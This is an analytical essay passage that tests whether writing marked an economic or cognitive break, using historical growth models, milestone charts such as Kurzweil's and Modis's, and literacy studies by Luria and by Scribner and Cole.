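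Hanson (1998), *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, makes the statistical case for the modes. Hanson took DeLong's series of world output, replaced its oldest figures with newer estimates, and fitted it with a sum of several quantities, each growing at its own fixed rate. The total follows a large, slow-growing quantity for a long time, until a fast-growing one that started out tiny overtakes it. With four such terms, the average error was under 2 per cent. On this model, only a handful of the thousands of large changes in economic history were fundamental. The others either made little difference to growth or would have happened on a similar scale at about the same time anyway.

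Even here, the number of breaks depends on how the model combines the growth modes. When Hanson simply added them, he needed an extra mode with a doubling time of 58 years, which dominated from about 1730 to 1903 and which he found hard to interpret. When he allowed the modes to complement or replace one another, he needed only three for the human economy, but the industrial doubling time was then 6.3 years instead of 15, and industry did not overtake the older economy until 2020. Neither version has a mode that takes over around the time of the first tablets. Farming overtakes hunting between about 4900 and 4700 BCE, well over a thousand years before the tablets.

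### What a jump in 3000 BCE would have looked like

If writing had caused a jump as large as the industrial one, a 60-fold speed-up, the economy's doubling time would have fallen from 900 years to 15. In 300 years the economy would have doubled twenty times, growing by a factor of slightly more than a million (2²⁰). If output per person had stayed the same, the population would have grown from roughly 14 million in 3000 BCE to about 15 trillion by 2700 BCE.

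That didn't happen, so it is more useful to ask whether growth rose at all. *Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer, 1993) compiles estimates of world population from one million BCE to 1990. Population is a reasonable measure of the economy for most of this period, because people who found ways to produce more food mostly had more surviving children instead of becoming richer. The growth rates below are Kremer's, and the doubling times follow from them.

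| Period | World population (millions) | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5000–4000 BCE | 5 to 7 | 0.034% | About 2,060 years |
| 4000–3000 BCE | 7 to 14 | 0.069% | About 1,000 years |
| 3000–2000 BCE | 14 to 27 | 0.066% | About 1,060 years |
| 2000–1000 BCE | 27 to 50 | 0.062% | About 1,130 years |
| 1000–500 BCE | 50 to 100 | 0.139% | About 500 years |

Growth was slightly slower in the millennium after 3000 BCE than in the one before. Measuring from 2600 BCE, when scribes were writing connected texts, doesn't show an acceleration either, because growth slowed a little more in the second millennium BCE.

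The growth rate in this table doubled twice, first around 4000 BCE, before anyone could write, and again around 1000 BCE. Someone arguing for the alphabet's importance could cite the second doubling, since alphabets were spreading around the Mediterranean in the following centuries. But iron tools were spreading too, and the faster growth did not last. The rate was back to 0.062 per cent in the last two centuries BCE, and Kremer's figures show no growth between 200 and 400 CE.

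Printing didn't produce an immediate jump in growth either. World population grew by 0.25 per cent a year in the sixteenth century, compared with 0.19 per cent in the fifteenth, when Europe was recovering from the Black Death, and 0.19 per cent in the eleventh. Population then stayed flat from 1600 to 1650, during the Thirty Years' War and the fall of the Ming dynasty, and began a sustained rise only afterwards. By then, farmers in Europe and Asia also had potatoes and maize from the Americas, so a world total can't isolate the effect of printing. Economic historians have instead studied whether individual cities grew faster after getting a press.

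### How far to trust the figures

Ben Garfinkel's *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) calls most premodern growth data "extremely unreliable". As far as he could tell, Kremer's estimates for 10,000 to 400 BCE all derive from one speculative paragraph in a much older book. Kremer's main source for these dates is Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones's 1978 atlas of population history. They were fairly candid about their methods, writing "we haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often", a passage David Roodman quotes in a 2020 post for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy.

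Other datasets mostly don't provide independent confirmation. *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?* (Jones 1999) reuses Kremer's population figures. What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023) traces DeLong's output series to Kremer as well, and notes that the economic historian Angus Maddison drew heavily on McEvedy and Jones for the period before 1500. Hanson's curve therefore rests on the same guesses as the table above. *Historical Estimates of World Population*, which compares the published series, lists estimates of 5 to 20 million people for 5000 BCE. Its only estimates for 4000, 3000, 2000 and 1000 BCE are from McEvedy and Jones.

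The figures are also suspiciously regular. From 4000 to 1000 BCE the population almost exactly doubles every thousand years, which is roughly what someone would get by drawing a smooth curve between two better-supported dates. Kremer considers whether McEvedy and Jones filled some gaps this way. If they did, the absence of a bend at 3000 BCE reflects their method and isn't evidence about whether writing changed the growth rate.

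Errors in the population estimates couldn't conceal a jump on Hanson's scale, though. If the true population was half the estimate for 3000 BCE and twice the estimate for 2000 BCE, it grew from 7 million to 54 million, doubling about every 340 years. Errors of this size could conceal a roughly threefold speed-up, which would have been an important event, but not a sixtyfold one. Even a tenfold speed-up lasting the whole millennium would have turned 14 million people into about 30 billion.

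A local effect is much easier to miss. In 3000 BCE only a few regions had any form of writing. Suppose, for illustration, that they held a tenth of the world's people, and that writing doubled their growth rate while everyone else continued to double every thousand years. By 2000 BCE the world would have had about 31 million people instead of 28 million. No estimate for this period is accurate enough to detect that difference. But the literate regions would have quadrupled in population while their neighbours doubled, and a historian of Mesopotamia would rightly consider this a major finding.

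The series also can't show people becoming richer without becoming more numerous, because DeLong used a simple formula to estimate early output per person from the rate of population growth. If scribes had made life in Sumerian cities more comfortable without raising the birth rate, Hanson's data would not show it.

Archaeology may eventually provide a better test. Some of the datasets that Garfinkel examined estimate a region's population in each period from the number of radiocarbon-dated remains. In the Effective Altruism Forum discussion of *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, he says that these studies typically find a surge of growth in a particular millennium and usually attribute it to intensive farming. He isn't sure how well supported that explanation is, and thinks there is about a one-in-three chance that the data are almost useless for judging the shape of long-run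 growth. Still, comparing these curves for regions with and without writing would be a better way to study its effect on growth than using world totals.

The remaining possibility is that writing started something that took a long time to become visible. Hanson's model allows for a delay, since a new growth mode can begin as a tiny part of the old economy, but it also limits how long the delay can last. If a sector that doubled every 15 years had made up one millionth of the farming economy in 3000 BCE, it would have caught up with the rest within about 300 years. A delay of more than four thousand years therefore can't be explained by the new mode starting small. Someone who attributes steam-age growth to writing is claiming that writing was a step towards the industrial revolution, which may well be true.

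### One long acceleration

These figures can also be read without dividing them into Hanson's eras. In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted about two thousand years of population estimates with a hyperbola, a curve that becomes infinite at a definite date. Rounded off, their equation puts world population at 179 billion divided by the number of years left until late 2026, so the population doubles each time the remaining period halves. The next doubling should have taken about five centuries from the year 1000, when a little over a thousand years remained, and 33 years from 1960, when 67 remained. Growth speeds up continuously on this curve, and no date before the end stands out as a break.

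The final date was Friday, 13 November 2026, which has now passed with a little over 8 billion people alive. Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, reports that the equation's projections were fairly accurate until about 1993. They then failed because people chose to have fewer children. The exact day was a joke, since it was von Foerster's birthday, and the fitted date had a margin of error of five and a half years either way. Rocha (2026), who discussed the paper with von Foerster, says in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster’s “doomsday” equation* that von Foerster never expected the population to explode. He wanted to show that people cannot safely use a fixed curve to predict a system that adapts.

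Kremer gave an economic explanation for the curve. In his basic model, technology limits population, and population drives technology. Land is fixed, so each extra worker adds less output than the last, and population rises until income per person falls back to the level at which population stops growing. If land earns a third of output, a technology that raises productivity by 1 per cent supports about 3 per cent more people. A new idea takes the same effort to discover however many people use it, so if each person has the same chance of inventing something, twice as many people should improve technology twice as fast.

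Together these give an equation for population p:

growth rate of p = g × p / (1 − α)

Here g is the average person's inventiveness and 1 − α is land's share of output. The growth rate is proportional to the population, so each increase in population speeds up the next one. This is the φ = 2 case of the growth model that Sandberg discusses, in which population would become infinite in a finite time. Kremer avoids this with a fuller version of his model, in which people eventually become rich enough to want fewer children.

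Kremer used a natural experiment as supporting evidence. Around 10,000 BCE, rising seas cut the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and the small Flinders Island off from one another. If larger populations invent more, the larger regions should have pulled ahead. By 1500, the regions ranked in the same order by technology as by size. The Old World came first, followed by the Americas, Australia and Tasmania, while the people of Flinders Island had died out. Kremer puts the chance of the four surviving regions falling into this order by luck at 1 in 24. He doesn't discuss writing here, but it fits the ranking, since people invented it only in the two largest regions. On this view, writing looks at least as much like a product of large populations as a cause of them.

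Writing could still have a role in Kremer's equation by raising g. If literate people invented more, growth after 3000 BCE should have been faster than population alone would predict. In his figures, the population doubled between 4000 and 3000 BCE, which alone should have doubled the growth rate, but the rate fell slightly. The figures are too poor to conclude that writing made people less inventive.

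Kremer's own theory fits the same period poorly. His fitted line adds roughly half a percentage point of annual growth for every billion people. It predicts growth of about 0.007 per cent a year for the 14 million people of 3000 BCE, roughly a ninth of the rate in his table. The mismatch barely affects the overall fit, since both numbers are tiny compared with the 2 per cent growth of the 1960s. A good fit over a million years is therefore very weak evidence about the millennia in which people began to write. The figures for 4000 to 1000 BCE look more like Hanson's steady farming era, unless McEvedy and Jones created that steadiness by smoothing them.

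Roodman's post extends the idea from population to world output since 10,000 BCE. He plots output against the time remaining until 2047, both on logarithmic scales. The points lie close to a straight line, on which the agricultural and industrial revolutions "shrink to gentle ripples". Roodman then built a model of this growth with random shocks, to test whether the ripples were larger than chance would produce. When he fitted it only to data up to 1700, actual output in 1820 was higher than in about 95 per cent of the simulated futures. The figures for 1870 and 1913 were also surprisingly high, even after he refitted the model to include the earlier growth. Three such results in a row strongly suggested to him that nineteenth-century growth broke with the past. He ran this check only for dates from 1600 onwards, so it doesn't show whether anything unusual happened around 3000 BCE.

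The dispute between the two readings is partly about how complex a model the data can justify. In Hanson's test, the best hyperbola had an average error of 10 per cent, compared with under 2 per cent for his four exponentials. But the four exponentials should fit better, because they have eight adjustable numbers and a hyperbola has two or three. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, made this point in the forum discussion and added that if growth speeds up at random, historians can always pick out a fast period and call it a revolution.

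Garfinkel finds that the evidence fits a single transition around the industrial revolution at least as well as a long acceleration. He let the growth rate vary with a power of population and, using the estimates up to 1700, found an exponent between about −0.2 and 0.5. An exponent of 0 means steady exponential growth, and Kremer's theory requires an exponent of 1. Roodman replied in the forum discussion that any exponent above 0 still produces ever faster growth, and that his own estimate for world output is about 0.55. But he accepts that the accelerations "may be best seen as episodic".

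Garfinkel takes separate eras seriously mainly because their economies worked differently. Nomadic foragers could not accumulate much capital. In farming societies, most people worked the land, energy came from plants and muscle, goods and news travelled no faster than wind or animals could carry them, and nearly everyone was poor and uneducated. Industrial societies changed all of this within a few centuries, but writing changed hardly any of it. A Mesopotamian farmer in 2000 BCE, thirteen centuries after the first tablets, still lived in an economy with all of these features of farming societies.

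If growth accelerated continuously, there are no separate past jumps to count, and writing is at most one of many contributions to a long rise in growth. Farming then drops off the list too, and industry may stay on it only because of Roodman's three surprising dates. Neither side of this debate supports counting writing as a distinct economic break.

### An information technology before each jump?

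Hall accepts Hanson's two jumps but thinks each had a precursor. He calls this pattern a "ka-boom", in which the "ka" is a new way of handling information and the "boom" is the physical application of what people have learned. He places printing and science before industry, and writing and proto-writing, including cave pictures and tally marks, before farming. He considers computers and the internet the "ka" for the jump he expects next.

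His best evidence concerns industry. The number of scientific papers has doubled about every 15 years since the 1700s, and the mature industrial economy later grew at the same pace. Hanson had noticed in 1998 that scientific journals were doubling every 15 years from about 1750, when world output still took around a century to double. A new growth mode should start like this, small but growing fast. But Hanson thought the coincidence only weakly suggestive, and it depends on what one counts, since important discoveries doubled every 20 years and the number of American engineers every 10. The industrial doubling time is also 6.3 years, rather than 15, in the version of his model that Hanson prefers.

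Hall has no comparable number for farming. He concedes that nobody can measure how fast proto-writing grew, and calls this part of his argument "a shot in the dark". The dates are a bigger problem, since people were farming thousands of years before they wrote. Clay tokens don't solve this, because the people who used them were already farmers. Only pictures and tallies, such as the disputed notches on the oldest bones, predate farming.

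If those notches count as records, the precursor came about 30,000 years before farming, whereas printing came only about three centuries before industry. Hall could fairly reply that change was slower in the hunting era, and that both delays are short relative to the doubling times of their eras. Thirty thousand years is about an eighth of a hunting-era doubling time, and three centuries is a third of a farming-era one. The pattern is therefore possible, but it rests on only two cases, one of which depends on notches that may not be records.

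Hanson explains the farming jump differently. His 2022 post suggests that people became numerous and settled enough to form a connected network of travel, trade and conquest, through which innovations could spread. His best guess for industry is close to Hall's, that networks of experts in Europe shared techniques over long distances through mathematics and Latin. Such networks could hardly have worked without writing, which is probably the best economic argument for its importance. But this argument doesn't support Hall's pattern. Full writing improved the handling of information far more than notches on a bone did, so under that pattern it should have produced its own boom, but the growth figures show none for more than four thousand years.

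## What charts of historical milestones can show

Futurists also measure acceleration by listing major past events and timing the gaps between them. Kurzweil published the best-known chart of this kind, which includes writing. He meant the chart to show smooth acceleration rather than breaks in the trend, so writing's place on it is not evidence that writing was a singularity.

### Kurzweil's countdown

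The chart, "Countdown to Singularity", appears in Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). The horizontal axis shows the number of years since an event, and the vertical axis shows the years until the next event on the list. Both axes are logarithmic, so the step from 10 years to 100 is the same length as the step from 1,000 to 10,000. The first gap, from the origin of life to complex cells, is two billion years, and the last, from the personal computer to the World Wide Web, is fourteen years. The points fall close to a straight line, which Kurzweil reads as continual acceleration.

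Writing and the wheel share a point between agriculture and the first city-states, and printing and the experimental method share one just before the industrial revolution. Both points sit near the line. The line does not drop to a lower level at writing, as it would if writing had permanently raised the pace of change and made the gaps between later milestones much shorter than the earlier trend implied.

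Kurzweil treats historical milestones, including writing and printing, as paradigm shifts that build on one another and lead towards a single future Singularity.

A critic could object that Kurzweil chose events that fit. *Countdown to Singularity*, on the book's website, gives sources for the events, including a database of cuneiform tablets and a pictorial history of wheels, but no rule for choosing them. Kurzweil responded with a second chart that combines fifteen lists, among them the astronomer Carl Sagan's "cosmic calendar" and lists from the Encyclopaedia Britannica and the American Museum of Natural History. The points form a thick band with the same slope as the first chart, and he concluded that the acceleration doesn't depend on his selection of events.

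### Modis's common list

Kurzweil took the lists from Theodore Modis, a physicist and forecaster. *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* (Modis, 2002) pooled 302 dates from thirteen lists and sorted them into time bins that are wider for older dates. The dates formed clusters, and Modis derived 28 "canonical milestones" from them.

He then tried to measure how much complexity each milestone had added to the world. He defined a milestone's importance as the complexity it adds multiplied by the time until the next one, and assumed that all the milestones are about equally important. This gives:

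complexity added = constant / years until the next milestone

*Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (Modis, 2012) dates writing and the wheel to 4,907 years before 2000, and the next milestone to 2,470 years later. It dates the printing press and the Renaissance to 539 years before 2000, and the next milestone to 316 years later. By its formula, which uses no measurements of complexity, printing adds almost eight times as much complexity as writing solely because the next milestone came almost eight times sooner. The method also can't show whether writing mattered more than neighbouring milestones, because it assumes that all milestones matter equally.

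One part of the 2002 paper comes close to singling out writing. Modis saw seven S-shaped steps in his curve, and placed writing and the wheel at the steep middle of the step he called "Civilization". The steam engine has the same position in the most recent step. But he had too few milestones to fit the steps properly, so he drew them to guide the eye. He also centred the Civilization step 6,130 years ago, more than a thousand years before his own date for writing.

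Modis openly criticized his own data in *The Singularity Myth* (Modis, 2006), a review of Kurzweil's book. He said that one of the lists consisted of his own guesses and that another had reached him without dates, which he filled in. The other twelve lists had heavily influenced both. One source was a biology professor's class assignment. Kurzweil had reached fifteen lists by adding one that was an average of thirteen of the others.

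The fifteen lists in the appendix to the 2002 paper offer less support for writing and printing than their number suggests. Of the twelve that Modis took from other people, seven have no entry between early humans or their art and the present, mostly because their compilers were interested in biology or the early universe. Four include the invention of writing, dated 5,000, 5,000, 6,300 and 40,000 years ago, and Sagan's has the alphabet instead. Modis supplied two of those dates, and the 40,000-year date makes sense only if the compiler counted marks in caves or the figure has an extra zero. Printing is on none of the twelve. It comes from Modis's own list and from one by Richard Coren, which a reviewer had pointed out to him.

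### How a list can create acceleration

People remember recent events in finer detail than older ones. Kurzweil's chart has separate points for the computer and the personal computer, which are only decades apart, but a single point for writing and the wheel, two unrelated inventions. Modis raised this problem in an afterthought to his 2012 chapter. A woman had told him he should have included Facebook, which she considered as important as the internet. He wondered whether people a thousand years from now would know what either was. He wrote that if events fade from collective memory over time, that alone could explain the pattern in his milestones.

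The most recent milestones also have the least outside support. Modis added his own list partly because the others neglected the twentieth century. Of the twelve lists, he thought only Sagan's addressed that century, and the format distorts Sagan's list. Sagan squeezed the history of the universe into one year, so each second stands for nearly 500 years, and he seems to have reported what happened in each second. His last eleven entries, from the first dynasties to the present, are therefore 400 to 500 years apart, and the list shows no acceleration since the first Egyptian pyramids.

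Merging or splitting events can also change the result. Splitting Modis's single point for writing into proto-cuneiform in 3300 BCE, connected texts in 2600 BCE and the alphabet in 1800 BCE would make the gap after the first point 700 years instead of 2,470. That gap would fall far below the line, and writing would look like a sudden burst of progress. All three dates are as defensible as the original one. Merging the computer, the personal computer and the web into "digital computing" would remove much of the acceleration at the recent end of the chart.

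Modis has changed how he groups events into milestones. In 2012 he dated agriculture to 19,200 years before 2000 and the first cities to 11,000. In *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity* (Modis, 2026), they form a single milestone 10,070 years before 2000. He calls the method approximate and says that Nobel laureates and other reputable sources corroborated his choices. Expert approval may remove silly entries, but another researcher can't use it to decide when to merge two events.

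### The same six events from 1800 and 2026

The logarithmic axis causes a separate problem because it cannot show the present, which lies infinitely far along it. If the time before the present and the gap to the next event both shrink tenfold together along a straight line, each gap is a fixed share of the time left before the present. If that share is a half, the next event comes halfway to the present, and the one after it comes halfway through the remaining time. Continuing the line this way puts infinitely many events before the date the chart was drawn.

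Six made-up events show how little this depends on the date. Each percentage is the gap as a share of the event's age, and it would be the same in every row for a perfectly straight line of this kind.

| Event | Date | Years to next event | Age in 1800 | Gap as share of age | Age in 2026 | Gap as share of age |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30,000 BCE | 20,000 | 31,800 | 63% | 32,026 | 62% |
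| B | 10,000 BCE | 7,000 | 11,800 | 59% | 12,026 | 58% |
| C | 3000 BCE | 2,500 | 4,800 | 52% | 5,026 | 50% |
| D | 500 BCE | 1,400 | 2,300 | 61% | 2,526 | 55% |
| E | 900 CE | 600 | 900 | 67% | 1,126 | 53% |
| F | 1500 CE | Not yet known | 300 | | 526 | |

The percentages are nearly constant in both cases, so people in 1800 and 2026 would both draw a reasonably straight line. The first line reaches its limit in 1800 and the second in 2026, although both use the same events. The extra 226 years add less than 1 per cent to the age of event A. They add a quarter to the age of event E, which is still a small shift on a logarithmic axis.

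Events exactly 1,000 years apart would form a flat line, so the axis alone doesn't create the appearance of acceleration. But a gap can never be longer than the age of the event that begins it, so no point can lie above the diagonal. If each event is between a tenth and nine-tenths as old as the one before, every point will lie within a factor of ten below the diagonal. On a chart that covers a factor of a billion, those points will look like a fairly straight line. Picking a few events from each scale of time will produce such a line almost automatically, so its straightness is weak evidence of a law.

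### Is the singularity always near?

The blogger Kevin Drum noticed that Kurzweil's chart stopped about thirty years before its publication. In a 2005 post for the Washington Monthly, Drum extended the line to the previous month and found that major inventions should by then have been arriving about a week apart. He accepted Kurzweil's forecast of intelligent machines but wanted to know why the Singularity was still forty years away.

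Kurzweil replied by email that nobody can validly extend a line on a chart with two logarithmic axes. Such a chart shows only that something accelerated in the past, and a forecast needs an ordinary time axis. This is a reasonable answer, but it means nobody can use the "countdown" to predict when the count will end.

Kelly used Drum's version to argue that the singularity is always near. He wrote that if Benjamin Franklin had drawn the chart in 1800, it would have pointed to a singularity in 1800, and that a chart drawn when cities first appeared would have pointed to one then. He called the singularity "a phantom that will materialize anytime you observe exponential acceleration retrospectively". The six invented events support his point about the chart. They also make it harder to use the chart to show that writing was a singularity, because a scribe with a suitable list of events could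 have drawn a line ending in 2600 BCE.

Kelly's mathematics is less careful than his conclusion, because he treats the straight line as a sign of exponential growth. An exponential curve is straight only when one axis is logarithmic and the other is linear. A straight line on two logarithmic axes is a power law, in this case a hyperbola, which does have a definite end date. Andrey Korotayev, who studies long-run history at HSE University, makes this correction to Kurzweil in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications* (2018).

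Korotayev's analysis is also the best answer to Kelly, because he didn't assume that the limit was the present. He turned each of Modis's gaps into a rate of milestones per year and let the fit choose the end date. The result was:

milestones per year = 2.054 / (2029 − year)

The formula gives about one milestone per century around 1829 and one per thousand years around 29 CE. A separate list by the Russian physicist Alexander Panov gave 2027 as the date when the rate would become infinite. Korotayev expects change to slow down around then instead.

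This method is better than reading a date off the edge of a chart, but only the latest milestones can distinguish 2029 from 2000 or 2060, because thirty years barely changes the age of anything ancient. Modis himself supplied those latest milestones. The formula gives an end date of 2110 when applied to printing alone and 1611 when applied to Greek democracy alone. Panov's list doesn't settle the date either, because he compiled it within a few years of Modis's and could have shared the same view of what was recent and important.

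Forecasts based on lists of milestones have a mixed record. In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change—An Update*, Modis says that new milestones should have appeared in 2008, 2015 and 2018 if the trend were exponential, but that he has seen none. The S-curve he preferred put the next one around 2033. His 2026 paper dates AI to 2023, 28 years after the internet milestone. In 2002, his exponential curve had put this gap at 13 years and his S-curve had put it at 38. He now expects the pace of milestones to slow, but that forecast depends on the same kind of list.

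Acceleration may be real even if a biased list of milestones is poor evidence for it. Other measures can show it without anyone having to decide which events were important. For example, the growth rate of world population was more than twenty times higher in the 1960s than when people began to write. But it didn't jump around the time of the first tablets, so it supports the claim that history sped up but not the claim that writing was a break.

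### What a sound list would need

Only two of Modis's thirteen lists, Boyer's and his own, answered his question of what the 25 most significant milestones were. A sound list would start with a written rule for what counts as an event, fixed before anyone looks up a date. The rule could require that, within 500 years, most people in a region changed how they produced food, travelled or kept records. It would also have to define when two inventions count as one event. A waiting period of perhaps a century would keep out events whose importance nobody can yet judge.

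The people who apply the rule, usually called coders, should not know that the researcher is looking for acceleration. At least two should work separately and report how often they disagree. They should search every period equally hard, and give a range of dates when archaeologists are unsure of the exact one.

Researchers could test for recency bias by listing milestones from histories published in 1800, 1900 and 2000. If the events always cluster near the year of publication, the clustering comes from the authors' point of view. If the charts from all three sets of books bend at the same date, the bend is more likely to be real.

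To test writing, researchers would also need to decide in advance how far the gaps between milestones must fall below the earlier trend after writing appears to count as a break. Coders should list milestones separately for Mesopotamia, China and Mesoamerica, so that researchers can check whether any break comes after writing appeared in each region.

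## Did literacy change how individuals think?

Growth rates and lists of milestones describe whole societies, but Vinge's singularity and Good's intelligence explosion depend on minds becoming more capable. Applying their definitions to writing therefore requires showing how it changed the people who learned it. Psychologists and anthropologists have argued about this since the 1960s. Much of the disagreement comes from confusing what a person can do while using a written page with what the same person can do without one.

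### A long multiplication

Donald Norman's *The Power of Representation*, a chapter of his 1993 book on mental tools, gives 306 × 238 as an example of a calculation that people need to write down. Someone working in their head might start with 306 × 200 = 61,200, and remember that number while working out 306 × 30 = 9,180. Adding the two gives 70,380, which they have to remember while working out 306 × 8 = 2,448. A last addition gives 72,828. None of the steps is hard, but forgetting a single digit makes the answer wrong.

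On paper the same sum looks like this:

```
     306
   × 238
   -----
    2448
    9180
   61200
   -----
   72828
```

The writer multiplies only one digit by another at a time. For the top row, 8 × 6 is 48, so they write 8 and carry 4. Then 8 × 0 is 0, which becomes 4 with the carried digit, and 8 × 3 is 24. The finished rows stay on the paper, and the columns separate the tens from the hundreds, so the writer has to remember only a small product and a carried digit. In *Cognitive Artifacts*, Edwin Hutchins describes written arithmetic as a cycle of making marks, examining them and making more.

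Cognitive amplification is a rise in what a person or group can do mentally when using a tool. Paper clearly provides this, but the writer's memory is no better than before, so without the paper they must again hold 70,380 in their head.

In *Cultural Amplifiers Reconsidered* (1980), the psychologists Michael Cole and Peg Griffin objected to the word "amplifier" for this reason. An electronic amplifier makes a signal stronger without changing its shape, but a pencil changes the task. A twelve-year-old with a pencil will remember a long list of words better than a university student without one, but the child is writing and reading while the student is memorising. Cole and Griffin concluded that the pencil "restructured the activity" and left the child's mental capacity as it was. Hutchins agrees, but adds that people get better at the skills they use often with a tool and may lose the skills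 it replaces.

The benefit also depends on the notation. Norman points out that Roman numerals are easier to add than modern ones. To add CCCVI (306) and CCXXXVIII (238), a Roman child could pool the symbols, sort them and simplify, which gives DXXXXIIII (544), without memorizing any sums. Multiplying the same two numbers is possible but very difficult, so even plenty of writing material would have helped a Roman little with that problem.

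Norman's other example is a game in which two players take turns claiming a digit from 1 to 9, and the first to hold three that add up to 15 wins. Suppose one player has 8, 4 and 5, and the other has 2 and 3 and is about to move. Most people need a while to see that the second player must take the 6. They see it at once if someone writes the digits in a square, with 4, 3, 8 in the top row, 9, 5, 1 in the middle and 2, 7, 6 at the bottom. Every line of three adds up to 15, so the game becomes noughts and crosses. The problem and the player are the same, but the player can now look for the answer instead of calculating it.

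Philosophers who count a notebook as part of its owner's mind would say that writing expanded the mind itself, though that depends partly on how one defines "mind". Researchers have tested the factual question of whether years of reading and writing change how people think when they have no text in front of them.

### The literacy thesis

The idea that literacy changes how people think is usually called the literacy thesis. The anthropologist Jack Goody and the literary scholar Ian Watt set it out in a 1963 essay, *The Consequences of Literacy*, arguing that the alphabet and the spread of reading in ancient Greece laid the basis for new categories of understanding and new logical operations. In a society without records, people gradually adjust their account of the past to suit the present, and nobody can detect the change. When earlier statements survive in writing, readers can compare them,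 notice conflicts and ask which is true.

The classicist Eric Havelock made a related argument in the same year. Greeks had preserved their traditions in verse, he argued, because rhythm helps people memorise. Once they could rely on written texts instead of memory, they could set out connected arguments in prose and examine them at leisure. Walter Ong went furthest, claiming in *Orality and Literacy* (1982) that writing had transformed human consciousness more than any other single invention.

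Goody later paid more attention to ordinary documents such as lists. A scribe listing things of the heavens and things of the earth has to decide where rain and dew belong, a question that might never come up in conversation. Goody thought such decisions sharpened people's categories and exposed contradictions between them, which led people to build more complex classification systems.

Psychologists turned this history into predictions about individuals. David Olson argued that practice with written argument teaches people to draw conclusions from wording alone. He also thought that literate habits produced categories such as "mammal". A farmer needs to know that cows give milk, but classifying them as mammals matters mainly to someone who wants to make general statements from which other true statements follow.

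Patricia Greenfield asked Wolof children in Senegal to sort pictures and objects into groups. Those who attended school switched more often between ways of sorting, such as by colour or by function, and explained their choices better. She credited written language, which has to make sense to a reader who can't see what the writer sees. She and Jerome Bruner concluded that societies with such tools "push cognitive growth better, earlier and longer than others".

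Sylvia Scribner and Michael Cole, two psychologists who had once speculated along similar lines, came to doubt the evidence. In *Literacy without Schooling* (1978), they pointed out that none of these experiments tested literacy by itself. Schoolchildren learn to read, but they also spend years answering questions from adults who already know the answers, which is good practice for psychological tests.

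The historical argument has a different weakness. *Unpackaging literacy* (Scribner and Cole, 1978) noted that a change in a culture's books doesn't prove a change in each reader's mind. A way of reasoning that began in writing can later spread through conversation, for example between a teacher and a pupil. Even if nobody could have invented formal logic without writing, someone today might learn it without writing a word. People who can't read may also pick up habits of thought from neighbours who can, in which case comparing the two groups would understate the effect of writing.

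### Luria in Central Asia

The best-known evidence for the thesis comes from the Soviet psychologist Alexander Luria, who led expeditions to Uzbekistan and Kirghizia in 1931 and 1932. The government was forcing farmers into collective farms and teaching many of them to read. Luria's team interviewed people affected to different degrees by these changes, from illiterate farmers in remote villages to young people with a year or two of schooling.

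In one task, they told people that all bears in the far north, where there is snow, are white, and that Novaya Zemlya is in the far north. They then asked what colour the bears there were. Many of the illiterate farmers would not answer, saying that they had never been there and that the question was for somebody who had. People with a little schooling usually said white. In another task, people had to say which of a hammer, a saw, a hatchet and a log did not belong. Those with some schooling tended to remove the log because the rest were tools, while many of the farmers kept it because a saw is no use without wood.

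Luria concluded that the structure of people's thinking had changed, but the results show only that the groups treated the questions differently, not that one group could not reason. A farmer who declines to describe bears he has never seen is applying a sensible rule, that people shouldn't vouch for what they don't know. He is not failing at logic when he rejects the psychologist's rule that he should take the premises on trust.

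The results also cannot show the effect of literacy alone, because the people who could read had also attended classes, sat through meetings and helped to plan the work of a collective farm. Luria did not claim that literacy alone explained the results. In the passages that Cole and Griffin quote, he credits "social and cultural revolutions" and lists planning for the future and the interests of the collective alongside literacy.

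Luria's findings were attacked in the Soviet Union. A critic wrote in 1934 that the theory behind them implied that people incapable of abstract thought were carrying out Soviet policy. Luria did not publish a full account until the 1970s. Cole and Griffin call such attacks intemperate but think they had a real basis. Luria meant to describe different ways of thinking, but he used almost the same terms to compare them as he used to compare younger and older children, so he ended up ranking them.

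Later work in Mexico suggests that schooling accounts for much of this pattern. Cole, Donald Sharp and Charles Lave chose Yucatán because people there had received varying amounts of schooling for decades, which made it easier to separate the effects of school from those of age. *Setting Up Shop and the Early Use of Ethnographic Psychology*, a history by Cole's laboratory (LCHC), summarises the results. People with and without schooling did equally well on problems about how everyday things work together. Schooled people were better at sorting things into formal categories, but not if the experimenter made the categories explicit. Unschooled people were more likely to treat a hypothetical question as a question of fact, as Luria's farmers had.

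The researchers doubted that even this showed a general gain from school. They wrote that a master carpenter can measure, cut and join, but nobody would expect those skills to make someone an electrician or a ballet dancer. A test made of school-like tasks may show only that people who went to school are better at that kind of task.

### Three scripts among the Vai

To study literacy by itself, researchers needed people who had learned to read without going to school. Scribner and Cole found them among the Vai, rice farmers on the north-west coast of Liberia. About 150 years earlier, the Vai had invented a script of some 200 characters, each standing for a syllable. They also used Arabic and English, and learned each script in a different way.

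| Script | How people learned it | Main uses | Share who could read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vai | From a friend or relative, in two weeks to two months | Letters, business records, family histories | About 20% |
| Arabic | In Qur'anic schools, at first by memorising | Prayer and religious study | About 16% |
| English | In government and mission schools | Government and the national economy | About 6% |

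Nearly all readers of the Vai script were men, and some men could read more than one script. Most boys in the Qur'anic schools learned to recite and copy Arabic verses without understanding the language. Vai readers, by contrast, already spoke the language of their script, and learning the script gave them no new body of knowledge. They also lived much like their neighbours who could not read, so comparing the two groups isolated the effects of literacy unusually well.

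Scribner and Cole did their fieldwork from 1973 to 1978 and published the full results in *The Psychology of Literacy* (1981). They began by giving more than 700 adults questionnaires and tests, including sorting and reasoning tasks like those on which Greenfield and Olson had based their theories. People with more years of schooling generally did better, especially at explaining their answers, but readers of Vai did not differ significantly from people who could not read at all. According to Spinuzzi's summary of the book, *Reading :: The Psychology of Literacy* (2018), only living in a town, not schooling, was consistently associated with sorting things by formal category.

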